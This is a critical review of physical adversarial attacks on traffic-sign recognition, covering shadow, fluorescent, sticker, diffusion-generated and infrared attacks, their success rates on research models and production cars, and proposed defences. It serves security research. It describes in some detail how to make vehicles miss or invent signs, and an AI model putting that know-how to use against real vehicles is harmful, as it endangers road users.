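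In the two studies on signs, PGD at ε = 0.05 reduced accuracy to 12% on American signs (LISA) and 41–51% on German signs (GTSRB). This doesn't show that American signs are easier to attack, because the networks differed in quality and the same ε may represent different amounts of noise.

Gradient computations and queries are not interchangeable either, since an attacker computes gradients privately but sends queries to someone else's system. The substitute model in the last row needs its 4,650 queries only once, while the swarm needs about 1,224 for each new image and so has used more in total by the fourth image. However, the swarm hardly ever failed, whereas three out of four perturbations from the substitute model failed.

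Pavlitska and colleagues list several attacks on GTSRB classifiers that need neither a swarm nor the model's weights. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model using only the labels that the target returned. Woitschek and colleagues estimated the gradient by changing all pixel values at once in random directions, which takes two queries per estimate instead of one for every value. Li and colleagues used a random search that changes square areas of the image. Any of these would be a stronger baseline for EAPSO than ZOO, which uses its queries on single pixel values.

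A moving car's camera captures a sign in many frames, and computing new noise for each one multiplies the attacker's work. At the swarm's CIFAR-10 query rate, fooling a classifier separately on all 30 GTSRB images of one physical sign would take 36,720 queries. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition*, argue that computing new noise for every frame is unrealistic at driving speed, even with gradients.

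An attacker can reduce the number of queries by changing the sign itself in a way that a few numbers can describe, as the swarms that place shadows do. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports such a reduction on GTSRB, using near-infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras record. Making a classifier read a priority road sign as another sign of the attacker's choice took about 300 queries on average and succeeded in up to 98% of attempts. For a yield sign, it took about 500 queries and succeeded in up to 85% of attempts.

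## Shadows and fluorescent patches placed by a particle swarm

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a particle swarm to attack sign classifiers with triangular shadows. Six numbers describe each triangle, two for each corner, so a swarm can search the possible shadows in about a hundred queries. AdversarialPSO needed more than a thousand to find faint noise for one small photograph. The shadow is easy to see, but a person would think it was an ordinary one.

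### From six numbers to a darkened sign

Each particle is a set of three points that form the corners of a triangle. To score it, the program draws the triangle over the cropped image and darkens the pixels that lie both inside the triangle and on the sign. It does this in the LAB colour space, which stores lightness (L) separately from two colour values (A and B), by multiplying L by a coefficient k and leaving A and B unchanged. A smaller k gives a darker shadow. For example, a lightness of 80 becomes 34 at k = 0.43 and 56 at k = 0.70.

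To check this model, Zhong and colleagues measured real shadows in 400 photographs. On average, the shaded areas had 0.43 times the lightness of the unshaded ones, 0.99 times the A value and 0.90 times the B value. Real shadows therefore shift the colour slightly, which the simulation does not model.

The classifier returns its confidence in the true class for the darkened image, and the swarm searches for the triangle that lowers this confidence the most. The search stops as soon as the classifier predicts another class. If the swarm reaches its maximum number of rounds first, it restarts from new random triangles, for up to five runs in all.

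### Why the estimated gradients failed

Estimating a gradient over six unknowns takes only seven queries. Zhong and colleagues tried this with the ZOO attack, but the estimated gradients either vanished or exploded. They suspect this happened because the corner coordinates are discrete and because each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it.

Suppose a corner of the triangle moves 0.3 pixels to the right and no pixel enters or leaves the triangle. The image stays the same, so the estimated slope is zero, although a larger move might well fool the classifier. A little further on, the triangle's edge passes over a few pixels at once and the confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.66. If the method happens to test a step of 0.001 pixels across that point, it estimates a slope of −0.04/0.001 = −40 per pixel, which is absurd for a confidence that can only lie between 0 and 1. Because the confidence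 is flat almost everywhere, with sudden drops, a slope measured over a tiny distance does not show its general direction.

A particle swarm still works when confidence changes in steps, because it only compares the confidence for one triangle with the confidence for another, without dividing by the distance between them. Its particles are usually several pixels apart, far enough to land on different steps.

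This is a good argument against tiny steps but a weaker one against estimated gradients in general. An attacker could move each corner by two or three pixels and use the resulting differences as rough slopes. The swarm needed 91 queries on average for a LISA sign, which would be enough for 13 such estimates. Someone with the network's weights could also give the simulated shadow a soft edge, so that the confidence changed smoothly as the corners moved. Zhong and colleagues publish no success rate for ZOO or for triangles drawn at random, so their results show that a swarm is sufficient for this problem but not how much better it is than a simpler search.

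### Success, darkness and restarts

The targets were LISA-CNN, trained on the usual 16 sign types, and GTSRB-CNN. The table gives the share of test images that each network misread, followed by the average number of queries:

| Shadow coefficient k | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (darkest) | 100% / 27 | 97.37% / 98 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% / 38 | 95.14% / 113 |
| 0.43 (average real shadow) | 98.23% / 91 | 90.47% / 127 |
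| 0.50 | 96.04% / 137 | 87.15% / 156 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% / 196 | 80.36% / 232 |
| 0.70 (faintest) | 72.71% / 293 | 66.73% / 343 |

The success rates include images that the networks had already misread without a shadow. This inflates the rates by at most 0.4 points on LISA and 1 point on GTSRB, because both networks were at least 99% accurate on clean images. The selection of images may matter more. Zhong and colleagues left out signs with an average lightness below 120 (on a scale that presumably runs to 255) because some were very dark or already in shadow, so the results apply to well-lit signs.

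The query counts cover only successful attacks. A failed attack uses all five runs, so the average number of queries across all attacks is higher than the table shows, particularly for faint shadows, which fail most often.

Extra runs helped less than extra corners, as these success rates at about the average darkness show:

| Shape and number of runs | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, 1 run | 95.91% | 87.76% |
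| Triangle, up to 5 runs | 98.36% | 90.74% |
| Triangle, up to 100 runs | 99.18% | 93.22% |
| Five corners | 98.91% | 93.72% |
| Nine corners | 99.59% | 97.59% |

A single run failed on 12.24% of the GTSRB images, and five independent runs all failed on 9.26%. If bad luck had caused every failure, all five would have failed on only 0.1224⁵, or about 0.003%, of the images. For most of the images that defeated all five runs, a triangle that works is either very hard to find or doesn't exist. Zhong and colleagues take the small gain from more than five runs as a sign that the swarm searches effectively. The result with nine-cornered shadows supports this, since the same kind of search reduced the failures to 2.4% even with 18 unknowns. They kept the triangle because a shadow with many corners looks unnatural and is harder to produce.

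### The filmed test

A shadow that works on one crop may fail when the camera moves. For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues therefore used EOT and scored each triangle by its average effect on the original image and ten altered copies, which required eleven queries per triangle instead of one. The copies varied in resolution, brightness, perspective, motion blur and the darkness of the shadow.

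The swarm also runs a second time. The first search finds a triangle that produces some wrong class, and the second looks for the triangle that gives that class the highest confidence. The aim is to make the classifier repeat one error in every frame, because a recogniser that takes a majority vote over several frames could correct scattered errors.

In the outdoor test, a camera approached a "speed limit 25" sign with a real shadow on it. LISA-CNN misread all 220 frames, and in 95.91% of them it read "speed limit 35", so a vote over the frames would have confirmed the error. Four tests indoors, with artificial light and 100 frames each, gave these results:

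| Speed limit on the sign | Frames misread | Most common error, with its share of all frames |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 35 (88%) |
| 30 | 100% | 35 (93%) |
| 35 | 95% | 30 (71%) |
| 45 | 100% | "Signal ahead" (76%) |

The 220 outdoor frames come from a single approach to a single sign, so they are much weaker evidence than 220 separate trials. Zhong and colleagues also drew the box around the sign by hand in each frame before cropping it, whereas a car has to find the sign itself. A detector might have missed the shaded sign, or framed it so loosely that the classifier received a different picture.

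The attacker can't choose the target class either. A triangle offers few ways to change a sign, so the attacker has to accept whichever error the first search finds. Some of these errors are mild, such as 35 read as 30. But in a simulation of a shadow that moves with the sun, GTSRB-CNN classified a German 30 sign as 80 for about two minutes, a type of error that Gao and colleagues grade as most severe. As the shadow moved further, the classification changed to 20 for 45 seconds and then returned to 30. Across the eight signs in this simulation, the errors lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

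### Retraining with random shadows

The obvious defence is adversarial training, with the swarm as the inner attack. But at 127 queries per image, the swarm would add more than a hundred passes through the network for every training image in every epoch. Zhong and colleagues took a shortcut and gave each training image a random shadow in each epoch. These are the results at k = 0.43:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Attack fails | Queries per success |
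|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, retrained | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB-CNN, retrained | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

The retraining barely reduces accuracy, and the attack then needs several times as much computation. The retrained networks still misclassify 59% of the LISA images and 74% of the GTSRB images under attack. Random shadows are a poor substitute for optimised ones in training, much as random noise is a poor substitute for FGSM, because the network learns to tolerate typical shadows while the swarm searches for atypical ones.

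### A map that ignores the shadow

Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, gave the classifier a fourth input channel besides red, green and blue. In one version, this channel contains a threshold map, which marks a pixel white if it is brighter than the weighted average of the 3×3 pixels around it, and black otherwise. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 200 is white if its neighbourhood averages 180. If a shadow multiplies every brightness there by 0.43, the pixel falls to 86 and the average to about 77, so the pixel stays white. The map changes only along the border of the shadow, where the neighbourhood is only partly in shadow.

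The other version uses an edge map, which marks where brightness changes sharply. People recognise a sign largely by its outline and the symbols inside it, and Wang and colleagues wanted the network to rely on these more. They also trained on random shadows and on sheared, rotated and shifted images, so the extra channel is not the only difference from the earlier defence.

They repeated the swarm attack on GTSRB five times and averaged the results. The table gives the share of images on which it failed:

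| Defence | k = 0.20 | k = 0.43 | k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63% | 9.53% | 33.27% |
| Retraining with random shadows | 15.89% | 28.38% | 55.30% |
| Threshold map | 73.82% | 76.63% | 78.57% |
| Edge map | 75.41% | 78.02% | 85.46% |

Clean accuracy fell by about one point, to 98%. As expected, the threshold map depends less on how dark the shadow is, but the edge map did better at every strength. The 28.38% for retraining is close to the 25.57% that Zhong and colleagues measured, which makes the comparison more credible.

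Neither map has a usable gradient, because each pixel is either black or white. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence works partly by gradient masking, so withstanding FGSM or PGD would be weak evidence of robustness. The particle swarm is a fairer test because it uses no gradients.

The query counts are less convincing. Wang and colleagues report 456 queries per successful attack against the edge map and 126 against retraining. But their figures for retraining almost exactly match the queries that Zhong and colleagues needed against the undefended network. Against the retrained GTSRB-CNN, Zhong and colleagues needed 465. The edge map therefore makes the attack fail far more often, but successful attacks take about as many queries as they do against retraining.

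Wang and colleagues also show how to express a shadow as a perturbation budget, which would allow robustness certificates to cover it. The lightness of a pixel runs from 0 to 100, so a shadow with k = 0.43 changes it by at most 57. That budget is too large to be of much use, because it would also let an attacker set every pixel to a lightness of 50, which removes all contrast between light and dark. A defence against triangular shadows doesn't need to withstand that. Wang and colleagues call their method a starting point and do not consider it robust enough for critical tasks such as sign recognition. The attack still works on more than a fifth of the signs, which supports their view.

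### Asking the archive

Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, defend sign recognition without changing the classifier. They rely on photographs from earlier years, which an attacker who shades a sign today cannot change. Their system uses the car's position to fetch three archived street images of the same sign, classifies them together with the current one, and takes the majority label.

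They tested it on five American signs from Google Street View, adding the shadows digitally. LISA-CNN misread all five, with confidences between 78% and 94%. Retraining with random shadows corrected the readings of the stop and yield signs, and the vote corrected all five.

The experiment used only five signs. LISA-CNN classified all 15 archived images correctly, so every vote started with three correct answers and the current image could not have changed the result. The experiment therefore measures how well the network classifies clean photographs of signs, most of them taken in good weather.

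The same vote gives the wrong result when a sign has really changed. If the authorities lower a limit from 50 to 30, three old pictures outweigh the current reading. Etim and Szefer suggest that the system issue a warning when the current reading and the archive disagree, which is sensible, but the car must still choose between the two. New signs, and all signs in countries without street images, have no archived pictures for comparison.

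### What the swarm optimises in a fluorescent patch

*ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the shadow with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow. The attacker can therefore switch the perturbation on for one car and off for the next, whereas a shadow is visible to every driver and affects every car that passes while it lasts. A revised version, *The Fluorescent Veil* (2025), calls the method FIPatch and reports the same main success rates. In *FIGhost* (2025), some of the same researchers used the ink for a backdoor attack, in which a poisoned network misreads signs only when a trigger appears.

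The swarm's task resembles the search for a shadow, with circles in place of the triangle. Seven numbers describe a circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its opacity α. The program mixes the circle's colour into each pixel that it covers:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · circle's value

A red pixel (200, 30, 30) under a yellow circle (255, 255, 0) with α = 0.8 becomes (244, 210, 6). The program then lightens the whole sign a little and the circle more, to imitate the ultraviolet light. When there are several circles, each needs seven numbers, so the swarm has 35 unknowns for five circles.

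The score has two parts, one for the attacker's goal and one for the total area of the circles, so that the swarm prefers small patches. Yuan and colleagues define three goals:

- Hiding a sign. A detector such as YOLOv3 gives each candidate box a confidence that it contains an object and a confidence in the object's class. The swarm lowers the product of the two. With values of 0.9 and 0.8 the product is 0.72. If the patch lowers the first value to 0.5, the product is 0.40, below the detector's threshold of 0.5, and the sign disappears from the output. The score also penalises overlap between the predicted box and the true one.
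- Inventing a sign. The swarm raises the same product, so that the detector finds, for example, a stop sign on a blank board.
- Misreading a sign. The swarm lowers the classifier's probability for the true class, as in the shadow attack. (The printed formula minimises −log p, which would raise that probability, so its sign must be a mistake.)

For the physical tests, the swarm again averages its score over simulated conditions, including distance, viewing angle, brightness and motion blur. It runs for 30 rounds and restarts up to five times.

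### Results on images and on film

In the digital tests, one circle per sign fooled eight classifiers, four trained on GTSRB and four on a Chinese dataset, on 99% to 100% of the images. Circles that the swarm optimised on one network also fooled another on 69% to 95% of the images.

The attack may transfer so well simply because the circles can hide most of the sign. Their radius could be as large as 15 pixels in a 32×32 image, and a circle of that size covers up to 69% of the picture at an opacity of at least 0.7. Any network will struggle with a sign that is mostly covered, whether or not a swarm chose the position. Success did rise with the radius, and circles near the centre worked best. Yuan and colleagues report no success rate for random circles of the same size, a comparison that would separate the effect of the search from the effect of covering the sign.

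Yuan and colleagues' figures also differ between tests. Inception v3, the most resistant of the eight models, misclassified 100% of the images with one circle in the main test, but only 49% in a test that varied the number of circles. Adding a second circle in that test raised the rate to 76%. A smaller radius in the second test might explain the difference between the two tests, though Yuan and colleagues don't say so.

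For the physical tests, they filmed signs with a car's dashboard camera on a closed road and ran the frames through the networks on a computer. A frame counts as a success only if the network also reads the sign correctly when the patch is off. The surrounding light made a great difference:

| Light on the sign | Inventing, YOLOv3 | Hiding, YOLOv3 | Hiding, Faster R-CNN | Misreading, ResNet50 | Misreading, MobileNet v2 |
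|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.31% | 91.59% | 87.81% | 100% | 98.93% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.22% | 69.19% | 64.91% | 94.26% | 92.15% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.63% | 31.48% | 25.92% | 84.12% | 74.59% |

The headline figure of 98.31% was measured in the darkest condition and excludes hiding, the hardest goal. Yuan and colleagues also write that inventing a sign works in clear daylight, but daylight that clear usually exceeds 10,000 lux. The brightest condition in their table was 3,000 lux, and all the success rates were already falling at that level.

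The attack also succeeded less often at higher speeds. Between standstill and 15 km/h, the success rate for making the detector report a nonexistent sign fell from 98% to 83% on YOLOv3 and from 91% to 77% on Faster R-CNN. The success rate for getting a sign misclassified fell from 99% to 93% on ResNet50 and from 100% to 83% on GoogleNet. Cars in towns drive at about three times the top speed tested. The camera was never more than 20 metres from the sign, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. On Inception v3, the attack was weaker at the far end of that range.

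### Five defences and their cost

Yuan and colleagues tested five defences against misreading: training with random noise, compressing the image, resizing or padding it at random, adversarial training on attacked images, and defensive dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and use. Across eight classifiers, the attack's success rate never fell below 96.72%.

That the first three failed is no surprise. They target faint noise, and a large coloured circle easily survives a little blurring or resizing.

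The other two results are weaker evidence about the attack than they seem, because both defences left the networks too inaccurate to use in a car. After adversarial training, accuracy dropped below 40% on seven of the eight networks and to 51% on the eighth. With dropout, all eight classified fewer than 60% of the normal images correctly. The success rates must also exclude signs that the networks misread without an attack, since an attack can't cause 97% of all signs to be misread when the network already misreads more than 40% of them.

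Retraining with random shadows, by contrast, had lowered GTSRB-CNN's accuracy by only 0.09 points. The difference most likely comes from the training procedure. Yuan and colleagues continued the training for ten epochs on attacked images only, which can easily make a network worse at recognising normal signs. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images would be a fairer test. So would using the threshold and edge maps, although a bright circle adds a strong edge of its own.

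Yuan and colleagues put more hope in high-definition maps, which a glowing patch can't alter, but maps, like the archived street images, are little help with a new sign. They also concede that they mainly tested the recognition component and not the vehicle. In both attacks, the researchers targeted their own networks, so the success rates don't apply to commercial systems, which other groups have tested separately.

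## Attacks on sign recognition in production vehicles

Manufacturers keep their recognition networks secret, so an attacker targeting a production car usually has to prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. The shadow attack, the fluorescent attack and the sticker attack that made the subject famous were never tested for transfer to production cars.

### Stickers on a stop sign

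Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two classifiers that most later papers attacked. They had the weights of both and used the gradient to design stickers that make a stop sign read as a speed limit. Their program looks for the change δ that will

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over photographs xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

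The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS penalises unprintable colours, and later patch attacks reused this penalty. J is the classifier's loss for the wrong class y\*, and Tᵢ shifts and rotates the stickers to match the sign's position in photograph i. The photographs show real signs at various distances, angles and light levels, and the program also crops and brightens them at random. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because simulated changes alone can miss physical effects.

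To decide where to place the stickers, the researchers first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The changes were concentrated where the classifier was most sensitive. They then ran the program again with a mask that confined the changes to those areas.

In the laboratory they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60° to the side. They also filmed it with a phone in a car that approached from about 75 metres at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. These are the shares of images that the network assigned to the chosen wrong class:

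| Change to the stop sign | Network | Wrong class | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

A car that took a majority vote over its frames would probably still have made these errors. But Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every frame by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the target class in only 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the networks still misread at least 90% of the images.

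*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recogniser in a production car, using altered speed limit signs made without access to the recogniser's model. According to the paper, the signs fooled the system consistently in real driving. This shows that attacks can transfer to a commercial product, but a result from one system cannot show how often they do.

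### Three known attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024. They do not identify the four, saying only that they are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits.

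They focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers stop the car from detecting a real sign. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests, one of which extends Eykholt's method to detectors. No code was available, so they rebuilt all three. Against the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, close to or above the published rates.

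Wang and colleagues computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gives six attacks for every pairing of a car and a sign:

| Car and sign | Does the car remember a sign it no longer sees? | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
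| Car 4, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Each test consisted of three drives past the sign, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the 30 attacks worked on all three drives and the other 28 never worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. One of the three methods had previously fooled an unnamed production car but failed on all four cars tested here.

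Three drives give only weak evidence about a single attack, since an attack that works half the time would fail in all three one time in eight. But the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 drives overall, which is good evidence that they seldom transfer.

The low speed may have made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 8 km/h, so they had more than 20 seconds to detect it. At 50 km/h they would have had less than four seconds.

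### What a car's memory changes

The middle column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its location and discarded them only after passing the spot.

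An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the share of frames, fᵢ, in which the attack works on each stretch:

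hiding = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − [(1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

Here m = d/(v·t) is the number of chances the car has to store a sign, where d is the distance at which it starts to detect signs, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store one. If the attack works in half the frames throughout the approach and the car has five chances, the probability of hiding a sign is 0.5⁵, or 3%, and the probability of making a false sign appear is 97%.

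The three printed attacks that hide stop signs succeeded in 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of frames on the models they were made for, but by the formula they succeeded in 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% of approaches. The rate for the extension of Eykholt's method fell so far because the attack worked in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. One of the other methods can also make a false stop sign appear. By the same formula, that version succeeded in 87.6% of approaches on the model it was made for and 64.2% on others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a sign.

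The percentages depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to store a sign, which Wang and colleagues could only show to be one second or less. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames at every distance, and a car at 30 mph starts detecting signs at 30 metres. The formula gives a success rate of 79% if t is a full second and 1% if it is a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range. The formula also treats each chance to detect the sign as independent, although a sticker that works at 20 metres will often work at 18, so it probably understates the success rate of hiding attacks.

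Memory doesn't explain the results on the four cars very well, although it should make signs harder to hide. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without a memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that had one. Poor transfer from the substitute detectors to the cars' own networks must account for at least some of the failures.

Neither formula covers attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, such as a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If the car replaces its stored reading with each new one, a misread speed limit matters only close to the sign, but if it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away.

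### Pictures that a car reads as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that makes a car's recognition system detect a sign where a person sees graffiti or a logo. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture guided by a text prompt. The prompt describes a traffic sign but replaces the part that people rely on, for instance by putting a ghost in place of the word "STOP".

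The program pastes the picture into street scenes, runs YOLOv5 on them and follows the gradient back to the generator's starting noise and part of its text input. It never adjusts single pixels, so the result still looks like something the generator would draw. The main loss takes the detector's candidate boxes that best match the picture's position and averages

max(0, threshold − confidence in the target sign)²

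With a threshold of 0.5, the main loss is 0.09 for a confidence of 0.2 and zero for a confidence of 0.6. A second loss keeps the picture close to the altered part of the prompt. In simulation, pictures made without the main loss fooled the detector less than 1% of the time. Those made without the second loss still fooled it, but often contained the word "STOP".

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. Research detectors detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The detection rate for a false 5 km/h limit was at least 96.6% in sun, under cloud and at night, but the rate for a false stop sign fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night.

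They then drove two production cars of different brands past the prints on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, with the print either straight ahead or to the side. The prints were meant to make one car recognise a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. A passenger watched the displays, and after each run they drove the car away to clear the sign from its memory. The intended sign appeared in 97% of the runs.

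The pictures are more conspicuous than this success might suggest. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took them for real signs, but fewer than half (41%) thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

### Why one study found 7% and the other 97%

Different testing methods are unlikely to explain the different results, because two of the researchers worked on both studies and the second study followed the first's advice on clearing the memory. The main difference is the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues tried to hide real signs, while Ma and colleagues tried to make false ones appear, which is much easier when the car remembers signs. A hiding attack also leaves a real sign in view, and manufacturers have good reason to train their networks to recognise signs that are dirty or partly covered. Networks that tolerate such flaws may also be more likely to accept a false sign.

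DiffSign's pictures also seem to transfer better between detectors than patterns computed pixel by pixel. In a simulated comparison by Ma and colleagues, an older appearing attack fooled its own detector in 98.6% of cases but six of the seven others in fewer than 7%. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. However, Ma and colleagues do not report driving the production cars past the older attack's pattern, so it is unclear how much of the 97% comes from the image generator and how much from the easier goal.

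The cars and signs also differed. Ma and colleagues tested two systems with one kind of sign each and acknowledge that other cars may behave differently. The two figures are compatible. Known stickers rarely hide a sign from the cars tested so far, and at least two systems will readily display a sign that doesn't exist.

### Patches along the edge

Stickers on the face of a sign cover the symbol that drivers look at. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead alter only a narrow ring along the sign's edge. A segmentation model finds the outline, and a second network generates a pattern for the ring. This second network is trained to lower the classifier's score for the true class, averaged over four randomly rotated, scaled and brightened copies of the image.

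Further loss terms make the ring match the colour and texture of its surroundings. The colour term applies from the start, but the texture term gains weight only once the colours are close, because people hardly notice a difference in texture next to an obvious difference in colour.

The edge of a sign is a plausible place to attack. Ma and colleagues tested false stop signs that each lacked one feature. Detectors accepted 82% of the pictures without text but only 62% of those without the usual shape, whereas people depended most on the text.

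Ji and colleagues tested the patches on four research classifiers and photographed printed samples from several distances and angles. The highest success rate they report is 90%. Like the tests on hand-cropped signs, these tests do not show how a car's detector would respond.

### Infrared light and a detector for it

The attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* leaves the symbol uncovered as well. It projects near-infrared light onto the sign except in a pattern of small squares, and works only on cameras without an infrared filter. The attacker searches for the best positions for the squares using only the classifier's scores.

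The researchers compared several searches on the same GTSRB images, which was not done for the shadow attack. A simple local search, which moves some squares at random and keeps any improvement, succeeded on 90.6% of the images with an average of 123 queries. A particle swarm did worse, reaching 86.4% with 150 queries, and squares placed at random without any search reached only 45.4%.

In the road tests, the researchers drove a camera past signs from 30 metres away and classified the cropped frames. The attack worked in 80% to 99% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84% to 98% at 30 km/h, depending on the intended error. The models were again research models, not a manufacturer's.

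The attack fails in bright light. In simulation, a GTSRB classifier misread 96% of speed limit signs as 20 km/h at 10 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Wang and colleagues measured at least 25,000 lux in their sunny car park, so the attack is limited to dusk, night or deep shade.

The same paper proposes a detector that counts the separate shapes a segmentation model finds on the sign and raises an alarm if there are too many. On images from a stationary camera, it reached an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, of 99%. On images from a moving car, the score was 85% and the detector missed a quarter of the attacked images, probably because distant signs are too small to segment well.

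The best threshold also fell from 22 shapes to 9 between the two settings, and the researchers chose both values using their own images. A car would need a rule that adapts to the size of the sign. An attacker could also use fewer squares. In simulation at 2,000 lux, 16 squares instead of 192 still made 57% of the speed limits read as 20 km/h, although the simpler pattern might be less reliable on the road.

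### From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

A car must detect a sign before it can classify it. Attacks on production cars test both steps, so they provide much stronger evidence than success rates on hand-cropped frames, which test only classification.

The car then combines its readings over time, which helps only against scattered errors. In one infrared test the classifier was wrong in 162 of 163 frames, so a check for sudden changes of class would have found almost nothing. Long-term memory can even retain a false sign that was detected only briefly.

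Conflicting map data can't explain the failures on the car park roof, because no map contains the signs that Wang and colleagues put up there. They found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in 13 brands. For 12 of these, including all those they tested, they found no evidence that the system also uses a map. According to the infrared paper, a car that reads 20 km/h where its map gives 80 would probably brake. This is plausible as a cautious rule, but the paper's experiments didn't test it.

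Finally, an attack affects driving only if the planning software acts on the sign. In many cars, sign recognition only informs the driver, who can ignore an obviously wrong speed limit. Wang et al. and Ma et al. judged success by what the car displayed, so neither showed an attack making a production car brake or speed up.

The only evidence of how these attacks change a car's driving comes from a simulator, in which Ma and colleagues had a car approach a false stop sign ten times per attack. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for three other patterns. They attribute the difference to the distance at which each attack works. In a separate outdoor test, DiffSign worked from 30 metres, but one of the older patterns worked only from about 15, which a car at 50 km/h covers in roughly a second. An attack can therefore fool the recogniser too late to change how the car drives.

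All these results come from researchers' own trials, and none of the studies reports such an attack on ordinary traffic. This lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard has little reason to suspect one.
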